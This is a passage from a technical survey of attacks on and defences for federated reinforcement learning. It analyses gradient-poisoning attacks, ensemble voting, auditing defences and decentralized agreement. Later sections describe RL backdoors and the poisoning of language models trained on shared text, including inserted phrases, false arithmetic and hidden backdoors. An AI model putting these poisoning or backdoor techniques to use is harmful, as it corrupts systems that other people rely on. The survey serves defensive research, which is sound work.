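The explanation fits FedPG-BR better than it fits the median, which is computed separately for each parameter. If nine of 30 agents send very low values for a parameter, the median falls between the sixth and seventh lowest of the 21 honest values. For normally distributed gradients, that is about 0.56 standard deviations below the honest mean. If the honest mean is positive but smaller than that, the median has the wrong sign. The older Trim attack pushes each parameter against its honest direction in this way, so it should be close to the worst case for the median.

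The reported returns are averages over ten test trajectories, so they measure how well the trained policy performs but not how much the result would vary if training were repeated.

### Why the earlier colluders failed

Fan and colleagues had found that FedPG-BR lost little performance when three of ten agents knew the filter and colluded. The share of attackers was 30% in both studies, so it doesn't explain the difference. Access to the honest gradients doesn't explain it either, because the partial-knowledge version of the Normalized attack did serious damage without that access.

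Fan and colleagues' colluders shift their gradients by 3σ in a direction the paper doesn't specify. If the policy has hundreds of parameters, a shift in an arbitrary direction is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so it does little to reverse that gradient. The Normalized attack instead starts from the honest gradient's direction and pushes against it.

The shift's size, 3σ, is also a poor choice. It comes from the proof's limit for the wide radius, but the server tries the narrow radius first. On CartPole with ten agents, the narrow radius is about 1.3σ. If all seven honest gradients pass at that radius, the server never uses the wide one, and it drops any gradient 3σ from the centre. Attackers who run the filter themselves can see that this shift fails and choose a smaller one.

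The earlier result therefore shows that FedPG-BR can withstand one strategy. Attackers benefit much more from being able to test messages against the filter than from knowing its rules. The Normalized attack depends on such testing, and Fang and colleagues name the attack's need to know the server's rule as a limitation.

### Tampering where the policy is undecided

The Normalized attack alters the whole update, regardless of which states this affects. Zheng and Chen propose an attack that concentrates on states where the policy doesn't clearly favor one action. The attackers don't need to know the server's aggregation rule. Zheng and Chen also cite critical path poisoning, a 2025 attack by Zhang, Wang and Cao, and describe it as "selective perturbation of critical model components". By that description, it targets parts of the policy network rather than states.

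The attack targets undecided states because small changes to the parameters shift the action probabilities most there. In a softmax policy with two actions, let p be the probability of the first action. If the difference between the two actions' scores changes by a small amount z, p changes by about p(1 − p)z. This is 0.25z when p is 0.5, about 25 times the 0.0099z when p is 0.99.

Zheng and Chen measure indecision by entropy:

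h(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) / log |A|

Here |A| is the number of actions, and h is 1 if all actions are equally likely and 0 if the policy always takes the same one. The attack selects states where h is above 0.9. With two actions, these are states where each action has a probability between about 0.32 and 0.68.

They prove that entropy and sensitivity rank states in the same order if there are two actions and the network's scores respond equally strongly to parameter changes in every state. With more actions, the orders can differ. For example, a state with action probabilities of (0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05) has higher entropy than one with (0.40, 0.40, 0.19, 0.01), but the second is more sensitive under the same assumption about the network.

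Real networks don't respond equally in every state, so Zheng and Chen also tested the link on LunarLander, which has four actions. They added small random errors to the observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Under honest policies, the median change was 6.6 times as large in the selected states as in the others. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the test changed observations rather than parameters. The scale is also unclear, since the measure can't exceed 1 by the paper's definition, but the reported median for the selected states is 1.62.

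A sensitive state isn't necessarily important. On a mild day, a heating controller may rate "off" and "low" almost equally because both earn about the same reward, so pushing it towards either would do little harm.

In this attack, a malicious agent runs the shared policy normally in its environment and computes an honest gradient. It then adds a push towards a preassigned action in the undecided states and rescales the result to the honest gradient's length. Finally, it clips each entry to a range based on its own past honest updates. The attack changes only what the shared policy learns from the update about the undecided states.

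### Three timings compared on LunarLander

Zheng and Chen tested the effect of timing by changing only which states the attack used. They measured damage as the honest policy's return minus the attacked policy's return. In their main comparison, attacking undecided states, which made up about 5.7% of the total, caused damage of 148. Attacking random states at the same rate caused damage of 92, and tampering with every state caused 37.

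These figures all come from the tests with five groups of agents, not from a server that trains one shared policy. Each group used FedPG-BR to train its own policy, and the five policies voted on every action.

The three figures also summarise different sets of runs. There were three versions of the environment, with one run in each. The 92 comes from the first version alone, while the 37 is a median over all three. The 148 is both the result in the first version and the median. The full results are:

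| States used | Share of states | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 5.7% | 148 | 137 | 371 | 219 |
| Random | 5.7% | 92 | – | – | – |
| Random, second test | 7.2% on average | 198 | 59 | 91 | 116 |
| Random | 15% | −16 | 50 | 274 | 103 |
| All | 100% | −4 | 37 | 50 | 27 |

In all three versions, tampering in undecided states did more damage than tampering everywhere, which is the clearest result in the table. Its advantage over tampering in random states is less certain. In the second test, that advantage was large in two versions, but tampering in random states did more damage in the first.

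The two tests of random timing also differed in that first version, at 92 and 198. That gap of 106 is larger than the 56 separating undecided from random states in the main comparison. The second test used slightly more states on average, but that seems unlikely to explain a doubling, especially since using 15% of states did no damage there. With one run per version, chance could account for much of the difference.

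Rescaling may explain why tampering everywhere does so little harm. All false updates have about the same length after rescaling, and a push in states where the policy is already decided uses up some of that length while barely changing what the policy does. The filter may also remove more of these updates because they differ more from honest ones. Repeating the comparison with a plain average, which filters nothing, would help separate the two explanations.

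The attack is also larger than the low percentage suggests. A malicious agent alters its update in every round in which it meets at least one undecided state, so the server may receive as many false updates as it would if the agent tampered in every state.

### The timing attack on a single policy

Zheng and Chen also attacked servers that trained one policy with all 30 agents, ten of them malicious. The table shows the mean damage over three runs:

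| Aggregation rule | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −57 | 351 | 2 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 71 | 114 |
| Median | 434 | 285 | 43 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 313 | 6 |

The attack severely reduces returns on LunarLander under all three robust rules. With FedPG-BR, the honest policies had returns of 163, 240 and 225, and the attacked ones had −59, −115 and −62. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the server training several policies. But Zheng and Chen compared timings only in the five-group setting, so these results don't show how much of the damage comes from choosing undecided states.

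In these tests, the trimmed mean dropped only the five highest and five lowest values for each parameter, although there were ten attackers. The result therefore shows what can happen when an operator underestimates the number of attackers, not how a correctly set trimmed mean would perform. The FedPG-BR settings include two "threshold scales" that the original filter doesn't have. Their symbols and values match settings of the Normalized attack in Fang and colleagues' paper, so the tested filter may differ from the published one.

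Under a plain average, the attack improved the LunarLander policy in all three runs, by 39, 71 and 62 points. This consistency makes chance a less likely explanation than it would seem from the mean alone. The attackers push towards different actions, and a plain average adds these pushes together. If the pushes are nearly balanced, they mainly keep the policy choosing actions more randomly for longer, much like the randomness bonuses that some ordinary training methods use to encourage exploration.

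On CartPole, all ten attackers pushed towards the same action, because the attack selects states where the two actions are almost equally likely, and opposite pushes there would largely cancel. The damage was still small under the plain average and the trimmed mean.

The method has a more basic problem with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. Policies for such actions usually sample from a normal distribution around a preferred action, whose entropy depends only on its width. If the width is the same in every state, the attack can't use entropy to choose between states. If the network sets the width for each state, the width stays large during training, and the attack selects almost every state.

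Zheng and Chen tested a modified attack against FedPG-BR on a continuous version of LunarLander. With a fixed attack strength, the policy improved in two of three runs, once by 170 points. When the strength adapted during training, the attack did about 82 points of damage in two runs, but the policy improved by 34 points in the third.

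## Voting among several policies and auditing agents over time

When all agents train one policy, every false update that gets past the server's filter affects that policy. Fang and colleagues, who designed the Normalized attack, propose training several policies in separate groups, so that a malicious agent can corrupt only its own group's policy. Other defences keep a record of each agent's updates, because a bias too small to notice in one round may become obvious over a hundred rounds.

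### Five policies and a vote

The server hashes each agent's ID to assign the agent to one of K groups. The assignment looks random, but the same ID always gets the same group. Each group trains its own policy with any aggregation rule. After training, a device runs all K policies on the current state and takes the action that the most policies choose. Ties go to the action with the lower number.

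The design extends *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which was built for classifiers. *FLCert* groups users by hashing their IDs, because users can't change their IDs after registration. An attacker who knows the hash function and can choose IDs before registering could still choose which groups to join, unless the server mixes a secret number into the hash.

The guarantee for discrete actions comes from counting votes. Suppose that, with honest training, a policies would vote for the winning action in some state and b for the runner-up. If f agents are malicious, they belong to at most f groups. At worst, each of those groups switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which leaves a − f votes against b + f. The action therefore stays the same if

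f ≤ (a − b − t)/2

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With five groups and a unanimous vote, the guarantee covers two malicious agents. A vote of 4 to 1 covers one, and a vote of 3 to 2 covers none.

The argument requires no assumption about noise, the size of false updates or how similar the environments are, because groups without attackers never receive anything false. It holds even if the groups use a plain average. An operator can also apply it to the votes seen after a possible attack. If all five policies agree and at most two agents are malicious, at least three votes come from groups without attackers, so honest training would have led to the same action.

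"Honest training" here means the same training run with the same chance events. Cao and colleagues fix the random seeds so that a clean group always learns the same model. The operator of a real building can't repeat last winter's weather, so they couldn't check the guarantee by retraining.

### When the action is a number

If the action is continuous, the policies rarely agree exactly and a vote makes no sense. Fang and colleagues use the geometric median of the K actions instead, and prove that f malicious agents can move it by at most

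2w(K − f)/(K − 2f)

provided f is less than K/2. Here w measures how much the policies would disagree without an attack: it is the largest distance between any one policy's action and the geometric median of all of them. For five groups, the bound is about 2.7w with one malicious agent and 6w with two.

Suppose five honestly trained policies would push with forces of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median is 1.0 and w is 0.2, so with two attackers the theorem allows any force from −0.2 to 2.2, including a push in the wrong direction. The true limit for a single number is much tighter, because the median of five values can't leave the range of the three that the attackers don't control. It therefore moves by at most w. The factor of 6 is useful only for actions with several components, such as the forces on a robot's joints.

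The policies may disagree widely to begin with. For example, three groups might learn to pass an obstacle on the left and two on the right. In that case, w is large and the bound allows almost anything.

Fang and colleagues also tried combining the actions on InvertedPendulum with a plain average and with a trimmed mean, and found both vulnerable. They say the trimmed mean fails because it treats each component of the action separately. But the action in this task has only one component, a force. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest of five forces is the median, and the version they tested probably dropped fewer.

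### Nine attackers in five groups

The main experiments split 30 agents, nine of them malicious, into five groups. The guarantee covers at most two malicious agents, and it needs at least three groups with none. If each group has six agents, a random split puts all nine malicious agents in just two groups about once in 6,500 tries.

The ensemble still raised returns under attack. Under the Normalized attack on CartPole, FedPG-BR's return was 101.4 with a single policy and 500, the maximum, with an ensemble of five. On InvertedPendulum, agents that acted at random limited the trimmed mean to a return of 152.7, while the ensemble reached the maximum of 1,000. On CartPole, the ensemble's results stayed close to those of honest training when it used three or seven groups, when there were up to 90 agents, and when 40% of the agents were malicious.

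This success must come largely from the robust rule inside each group, since most groups contained attackers. The ensemble failed when the groups used a plain average instead.

But the robust rule can't be the whole explanation, because splitting the agents doesn't reduce the average share of attackers. In about four out of five random splits, at least three groups have two or more attackers among their six agents. Attackers then make up at least a third of each of those groups, and 30% was enough to ruin the single policy.

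Voting may make up the difference by correcting mistakes that the policies don't share. If each of five policies independently picks the wrong action 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, which would fit the failure of plain averaging. Policies trained under the same attack probably share some mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The returns of the five separate policies would help settle this, but Fang and colleagues report only the ensemble's.

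The result with 40% malicious agents may also be partly due to luck. With 12 attackers among 30 agents, about a third of random splits produce three or more groups in which at least half the members are attackers, and no robust rule has a guarantee in such groups. The hash always produces the same split from the same IDs, so a favourable split would help in every run that used those IDs.

### What separate groups cost

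Each policy learns from six agents instead of 30, so the variance of its average gradient is five times as large. Without attackers, the ensemble's final returns matched those of a plain average over all agents. But two of the three tasks cap the return, so final returns on those tasks could match even if the ensemble's policies took longer to reach the maximum.

Each agent belongs to only one group, so it does no extra work during training. After training, every device has to run K policies, which takes little compute for networks with a few hundred parameters but a lot for language models with seven billion.

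The vote also protects agents only after training ends. During training, each agent collects experience with its own group's policy, so an honest building in a poisoned group is heated according to the poisoned policy. If agents followed the vote instead, their trajectories would come from a different policy than the one their group is improving, and they would need importance weights to correct for the difference.

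Increasing K, the number of groups, lets the vote tolerate more attackers but leaves fewer agents in each group. To guarantee an action against nine attackers, however ties are broken, the server needs at least 19 groups that all agree. With 30 agents, most groups would then have one or two members, too few for a robust rule to work. Such small groups were enough for Cao and colleagues to recognise handwritten digits. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, 100 of them malicious, their ensemble was provably correct on 81% of test images. A reinforcement learning agent in a group of one, however, learns only from its own experience and shares only its vote.

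### From one decision to a whole run

The vote guarantee applies to one state at a time, and a run may depend on the state where the guarantee is weakest. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in *COPA* for offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They split the trajectories into groups, trained a policy on each and let the policies vote. They use the term "bottleneck states" for states with thin majorities and serious consequences, such as the moment in the video game Pong when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

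One remedy adds up votes over the last few states, which can widen the winning margin if the right action rarely changes. It helped in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but was often worse than ordinary voting in Breakout and in a driving simulation, where the right action changes faster.

Wu and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the total reward by searching every course of events that an attacker could cause. This works only if the environment is deterministic. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction by adding random noise during training, so that no small part of the data can change the result much. If J is the expected return from clean data and the return always lies between 0 and b, the return after poisoning is at least

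e^(−ε)(J − bδ)

where ε and δ limit how much the poisoned data can change the probability of any training outcome. With ε = 0.69 and δ close to zero, the policy keeps at least half its return. In their tests, Liu and colleagues could guarantee this with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA.

Neither guarantee applies directly to a federation. Both hold only up to a certain amount of poisoned data, but a malicious agent can falsify as many of its own trajectories as it likes. A federated version would have to limit each agent's total influence.

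### An attack from inside every group

Zheng and Chen tested the ensemble with two attackers in each of five groups of six. Their attack pushes the policy towards a chosen action in states where the policy doesn't clearly favour any action. When the groups used FedPG-BR, the attack caused damage of 218.75 on LunarLander and 110.63 on CartPole. The theorem covers at most two attackers across all five groups, and this test had ten, so the results don't contradict it.

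The table shows the mean damage over three runs, with the damage to a single policy trained by all 30 agents in brackets.

| Rule inside each group | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80 (−57) | 121 (351) | 3 (2) |
| FedPG-BR | 219 (288) | 195 (71) | 111 (114) |
| Median | 176 (434) | 151 (285) | 9 (43) |
| Trimmed mean | 174 (193) | 324 (313) | 66 (6) |

The ensemble reduced the damage in seven of the twelve cases. It reduced the damage with the median on all three tasks, but nearly tripled it with FedPG-BR on Acrobot. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each case had only three runs. The CartPole figure for FedPG-BR, for instance, is the mean of 139.5, 0 and 192.4.

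On LunarLander, the attackers' target depends on their group. Two groups push towards firing no engine, and the other three push towards firing the left, main and right engines respectively. This is a good way to split a vote, but it requires attackers to know their group number, which seems to conflict with Zheng and Chen's claim that the attack needs no knowledge of the defence.

Votes were recorded during ten landings in one version of the environment. Under honest training, 7.9% of decisions were ties for first place, and in those states the theorem doesn't cover even one malicious agent. The attack raised the share of ties to 38%, and the policies disagreed in 98.2% of decisions. The mean return fell from 242.5 to −66.7.

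In one of the crashes, the lander was falling quickly at step 27 when two policies voted for the main engine, two for no engine and one for the left engine. The tie went to the lower-numbered action, no engine. Zheng and Chen treat this as the turning point, but the lander crashed some 200 steps later and more than a third of decisions were ties, so it's hard to blame a single one. The tie-breaking rule itself looks like a weakness, since in this task it favours switching the engines off.

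### Why the server needs a memory

Most robust rules treat each round as if it were the first. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that attackers can exploit any method whose result would stay the same if the agents' names were shuffled in every round, which includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For every such method, there is a simple optimisation problem on which attackers can keep the error above a fixed level however long training runs. The attackers bias their gradients by amounts small enough to pass for the noise in honest ones, and without names the server can't tell that the same agents do this every round.

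A server that can identify each agent across rounds can add up that agent's gradients over time. In these sums, an attacker's consistent bias grows faster than the noise in honest gradients, which partly cancels. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SafeguardSGD, which keeps such sums over a shorter and a longer window and permanently removes any agent whose sum is too far from a typical one.

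Their proof shows that the method almost never removes an honest agent, as long as every honest agent's gradient is correct on average for the same objective. Federated agents in different environments don't meet this condition. If one agent controls a stone building and the rest control light ones, its gradients differ from theirs in the same direction every round. Their sum drifts away as steadily as an attacker's, and the server would permanently remove the agent. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal "a decision of high risk". Instead, they have each agent send a running average of its gradients, much as agents do in Res-NHARPG, so that a consistent deviation is easier to detect.

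Another approach checks whether an agent's updates are consistent over time. As *FedRecover* (2022) describes it, the server predicts each agent's next update from its earlier ones and flags the agent after repeated mismatches. This may catch an attacker whose updates keep changing, but it could miss one that always pushes in the same direction, since those updates could be quite predictable.

All these methods depend on the same agents being malicious throughout. If attackers can take over different agents in each round, Karimireddy and colleagues' negative result applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates this using three workers that send running averages of their gradients. When the attack moved from one worker to another, training drifted towards a worse solution because each worker's average still contained false gradients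 from its time under attack.

### Two audits that missed their targets

Zheng and Chen tested two such defences against their own attack on LunarLander. Their preregistered criteria for success required both the median and the largest damage over three versions of the environment to stay below 49.7, and a federation without attackers to keep at least 90% of its normal return. Without either defence, the damage in the three versions was 148, 137 and 371.

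The first defence, an auditor, compares the direction of each update with that round's median update. Malicious agents scored clearly higher on average (0.586) than honest ones (0.215), but the auditor rejected only 31.5% to 33.0% of malicious updates. The damage was 49, 154 and 90, so both the median (90) and the maximum (154) were too high.

The second defence, an accumulator, adds up the evidence against each agent over many rounds. It caught 97.5% to 98.5% of malicious updates. It reduced the median damage to 38.2, which met that criterion, but the largest damage was 82.3, which did not. It also narrowly failed the test without attackers, with 88.6% of the normal return.

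The accumulator's main problem is that it rejected 22.7% to 31.8% of honest updates. With ten attackers and 20 honest agents, about a third of all rejected updates were honest. If the same rates held with one attacker among 30 agents, nearly nine in ten rejected updates would be honest.

Zheng and Chen attribute the remaining damage to the attack, but some of it may come from the defence. If the accumulator stops 98% of malicious updates, only about one in 70 of the updates it accepts is malicious. Even with no attacker present, the defence lowers a normal return of roughly 229 by 11.4%, or 26 points. Rejecting fewer honest updates might therefore help more than blocking the few malicious ones that still get through.

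The accumulator failed the test, but it is still a useful defence because it cut the largest damage from 371 to 82. Operators probably wouldn't accept losing a tenth of the return unless they thought an attack was likely.

### Watching what the policy does

Zheng and Chen suggest that servers monitor behaviour as well as parameters, though they haven't tested this. They list three things to look for: signs that an agent interferes only in certain kinds of state, repeated changes to what the policy does in the same state, and shifts from round to round in which states the agents visit.

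A server could do part of this without any trajectories. It has the policy and each agent's update, so it can apply the updates one at a time and see how the action probabilities change in a fixed set of test states. If one agent's updates always make "boiler off" more likely on cold mornings when the policy is undecided, this might show up within a few dozen rounds, even if each update looks normal as a list of numbers. The test states would need to be realistic. The server could take them from a simulator, or make them up for a heating system with three readings, but realistic states for a hospital look a lot like patient records.

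Tracking which states agents visit is harder to reconcile with privacy, because federation is meant to protect that information. Agents could send rough summaries instead, such as the share of time spent below 18 degrees, but a malicious agent can falsify a summary as easily as a gradient.

In Zheng and Chen's attack, malicious agents run the shared policy normally and alter only the update they compute afterwards, so auditing their trajectories alone would find nothing wrong. To catch them, the server would have to recompute each update from the agent's full trajectories, and it might as well then train the policy itself. Honest agents' trajectories would show that the policy had been damaged, but not which agents were responsible.

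Auditing updates requires the server to see what each agent sends. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) points out that many learning-based defences assume it can, even though secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy, gives it only a partial view.

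## Learning without a trusted server

All the defences described so far rely on an honest server. Agents can do without one by sending their updates to each other and combining what they receive. If every agent sends its parameters to every other agent and each takes the average, they all get the result a server would have computed.

In larger networks, each agent usually exchanges parameters with only a few neighbours, and information takes several rounds to spread. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use a common rule for averaging with neighbours. Agent i gives agent j's parameters the weight

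wᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

where d is an agent's number of neighbours, and it gives its own parameters the remaining weight. On a ring, everyone has two neighbours, so all three weights are ⅓.

In such networks, the attackers' positions matter as well as their number. If two attackers on a ring of 100 agents sit on either side of an honest agent, two of the three sets of parameters it combines are false, and no robust rule can protect it, even though the attackers are only 2% of the federation. Gabrielli and Tolomei, who studied ordinary federated learning, found that well-chosen positions made attacks more damaging even when agents used robust aggregation. Position makes no difference if every agent exchanges messages with every other.

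### Four agents, one liar

A server sends the same policy to everyone. Without a server, a malicious agent can tell each of the others something different. Suppose the three honest agents in the two-action task exchange their gradients for θ_A, and each takes the median of the four values it has:

| Honest agent | Its own gradient | What the liar sends it | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.3125 |
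| 2 | 0.125 | −1 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each median is a reasonable estimate of the true gradient, 0.25. But the agents now take different steps, so their policies differ and their next gradients estimate different quantities. They would all still learn to choose A in this task, but in one where a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a liar might steer some agents left and others right, and their combined gradient would suit neither group.

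Comparing messages may not reveal who is lying. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that agent 4 sent it a 1, but agent 4 sent agent 2 a different value, agent 2 knows only that either agent 1 or agent 4 is lying. Digital signatures would resolve this, because agent 1 could forward agent 4's signed message as proof.

### Agreeing on a policy

Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, add a step in which the agents bring their policies back together. Each round of their method, DecByzPG, has three stages:

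1. The agents collect either a large batch of trajectories, or a small one that they use to update the previous round's gradient.
2. Each agent sends its gradient to all the others, applies a robust rule to the gradients it has received, and takes a step.
3. The agents exchange their new parameters several times. After each exchange, every agent applies minimum diameter averaging (the average of the N − f closest messages) to what it has received.

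In each round, all agents must use the same batch size, which a server would normally announce. Here, each agent runs the same random number generator from the same seed, derived from the shared starting parameters. They all get the same batch size without communicating, so a malicious agent can't send them conflicting values.

The third stage works only if fewer than a quarter of the agents are malicious. In the four-agent example, a step of size 1 leaves the honest agents with values of 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.25 for θ_A. The liar sends 0.37 to agent 1 and 0.13 to agent 2. For agent 1, the three closest values are 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.37, so it moves to their average, 0.311. Agent 2 similarly moves to 0.189. The gap between them shrinks only from 0.125 to 0.122, and the liar can do the same after every exchange.

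With another honest agent at 0.25, these lies would leave 73% of the gap, so repeated exchanges would close it. But this example contradicts the proof's assumption that each exchange at least halves the gap. With three liars among 13 agents, an exchange can close as little as a tenth of the gap. The agents can make up for this with more exchanges, but each exchange takes 156 messages, each containing a full set of parameters.

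Minimum diameter averaging is too slow for large federations. Each agent can instead average the N − f sets nearest its own, but this version works only if fewer than a fifth of the agents are malicious.

### What the bound promises

Let a be the malicious share, f/N, and ε the length of the final gradient. Ignoring constants, the number of trajectories each agent needs is

a^(3/2)/ε⁴ + a^(1/2)/(Nε⁴) + a^(1/2)/(√N ε³) + 1/(Nε³)

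Without attackers, only the last term remains, which gives a linear speedup. The paper also presents a version with a trusted server, whose bound has only the last two terms and which tolerates any malicious share below half. For 13 agents, three of them malicious, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 1,690 trajectories without a server and 210 with one. A lone agent using the same method needs 1,000. The omitted constants could change this comparison, but the bound doesn't guarantee that joining a federation without a server is worthwhile. The speedup returns if the number of attackers stays fixed as the federation grows.

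The proof assumes identical environments and a network that delivers every message between honest agents on time. For the gradients, it assumes only bounded variance, whereas the proof for FedPG-BR assumes a bound on the error of every trajectory. It may also leave out a few agents from the honest majority.

The experiments gave better results than the bound guarantees. They used CartPole and LunarLander, with 13 agents, three of them attackers. The attackers took random actions, sent large random gradients, or chose gradients that brought the average close to zero. Under each attack, the federation learned faster than a lone agent and nearly as fast as an honest federation that used plain averaging. With plain averaging, the last two attacks were highly effective on CartPole. Random actions did little harm there but stopped learning on LunarLander.

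None of these attacks, as described, relies on sending different messages to different agents, so they hardly test the agreement stage. The paper also predates the Normalized attack. Later work on this problem includes *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) and *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. For example, a heating controller might work normally until the thermostat reports an unusual sequence of temperatures, then switch the boiler off. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) explains that the attacker wants a high success rate on inputs with the trigger and normal performance on all others.

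Average return is therefore a poor way to detect a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one episode out of 1,000 and cuts the return from 500 to 0, the average falls only to 499.5. A test of ten episodes, the number Fang and colleagues used, has a 99% chance of not including the trigger. Most studies of attacks on federated reinforcement learning measure only average return, so a perfect backdoor would look like a failed attack.

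*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that backdoors can also be hard to detect when agents combine their updates. Honest training may do nothing to remove them. If a sensor reading is always 0 in normal use, the honest gradient for the weight on that reading is also 0. If one agent in ten is an attacker and sends 0.1 for this weight every round, the average gradient is 0.01, and the weight moves by 3 over 300 rounds with a step size of 1. Using the median instead of the average would stop this, since most agents send 0, but a filter based on the distance between whole gradients might not.

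In *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024) divide a backdoor among several attackers. Their agents share policies without a server and average the action probabilities. The trigger changes the state in directions where the state hardly varies during normal operation. Each attacker trains a policy that responds to only some of these directions, and an honest agent that averages all the policies acquires the whole backdoor. Each attacker's policy should look more normal than one with the complete backdoor.

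Their introductory example is a maze in which two attackers each learn that a different part of the shortest route is blocked. Each can still get past its own obstacle, but an honest agent that learns from both takes a longer route, even though its own maze has no obstacle. Unlike the damage from a true backdoor, this damage would show up in the agent's ordinary return.

Gao and colleagues prove that the combined policy's action probabilities differ from those of the intended backdoor policy by at most 2LB, where L limits how sharply the policy responds to changes in the state and B limits the size of the triggered states. This bound is weak evidence that the attack works. It doesn't shrink as more attackers join, and it holds trivially if LB is 1 or more, because two sets of action probabilities can't differ by more than 2. A policy that ignores the trigger also satisfies the bound, as long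 as normal states are no larger than triggered ones.

The experiments are more convincing. On two Atari video games, Breakout and Seaquest, scores were much lower with the trigger than without it. The effect was similar to that of TrojDRL, an earlier attack that doesn't divide the backdoor. But Gao and colleagues didn't test any defence or detector, so they haven't shown that dividing a backdoor makes it harder to find. *SoK* (2026) examines whether such attacks on federated learning in general benefit from splitting the trigger or simply from having more attackers.

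### Language models that learn from shared text

Several projects now use strangers' computers to train language models with reinforcement learning. FedAgent's clients exchange model parameters, but these systems often exchange the text that the models generate. A model's response to a question is a trajectory, so sharing it isn't federated learning as defined here. The participants mainly contribute computing power, and their experience isn't private.

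In *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025), eight small language models learned to solve reasoning puzzles. Each model trained on eight questions per round, some with its own answers and some with answers from the others. With four of each, the models earned nearly twice as much total reward as when they trained alone. With two of their own and six from others, they earned less and their performance fluctuated more. The comparison is slightly biased towards sharing, because models that shared could replace uninformative answers from others, while models that trained alone couldn't replace their own.

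Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed how a participant can exploit such sharing when the models learn with GRPO. GRPO gives a whole response a single score, so if a correct answer contains an irrelevant phrase, training reinforces the phrase as well. Suppose one of four participants is malicious, and each participant writes three responses to a question. All three malicious responses are correct and contain the phrase, while three of the nine honest responses are correct. The average reward is 0.5, so all six correct responses score above average, and half of them contain the phrase.

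Blagoev and colleagues taught honest participants' models four kinds of unwanted behaviour when a quarter of the participants were malicious. They also tested two defences. In the first, participants check that every token (a word or part of a word) in a response is among the 50 most likely according to their own copy of the model. In the second, a separate language model checks each response, and any it labels malicious gets no reward.

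| Unwanted behaviour | Without a defence | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% success within 40 training steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Honest models unlearned it after step 50 |
| Loading the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

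These attacks need no trigger, but like backdoors they can leave the measured reward intact. The long answers are especially hard to stop because the shared model generates every token in them. The attacker only samples many responses and submits the longest correct one. A length limit would help, but it could cut off honest participants' answers to difficult questions.

The judge accepted less than 4% of the responses with the phrase or the false sum, but it rejected about a quarter of a set of good, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 37% of responses with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by writing responses to fool the judge.

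### Checking work from untrusted computers

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Anyone could contribute a computer to generate answers, but trusted machines checked the answers and updated the model. The system could therefore use untrusted computers, but it still depended on a trusted centre.

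Each worker sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity along with its answer. A validator ran the correct model over the finished text and compared fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The validator checked only a random sample, and workers that failed faced a penalty and removal. Other checks prevented workers from choosing easy questions or saving effort by ending answers early.

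A matching fingerprint shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a similar system that pays its workers, some of whom exploited this weakness. The system's validators now also check whether the probabilities of the chosen tokens look typical of the correct model. Because the trainer uses answers before the checks are complete, false answers can still influence about six minutes of training.

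Such checks don't always need a trusted validator. *VeriLLM* (2025) lets anyone verify text generated by a network of computers with about 1% extra computation, though it was designed for running models, not training them. If participants also used published random seeds and software that gives identical results on every machine, they could reproduce each answer exactly, which would expose even a worker that generates many honest answers and submits the longest.

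Other projects split the model among computers, so participants exchange internal signals instead of finished answers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant holding one part of a language model can plant a backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary performance. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a way to detect tampering with these signals that worked well in tests with hundreds of computers.

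When participants share text, others can check the answers largely because the tasks are public. Anyone can confirm the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program's tests. The owner of a heating controller could publish every trajectory, but outsiders could not confirm that the temperatures and rewards were real.

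## What shared updates reveal about private trajectories

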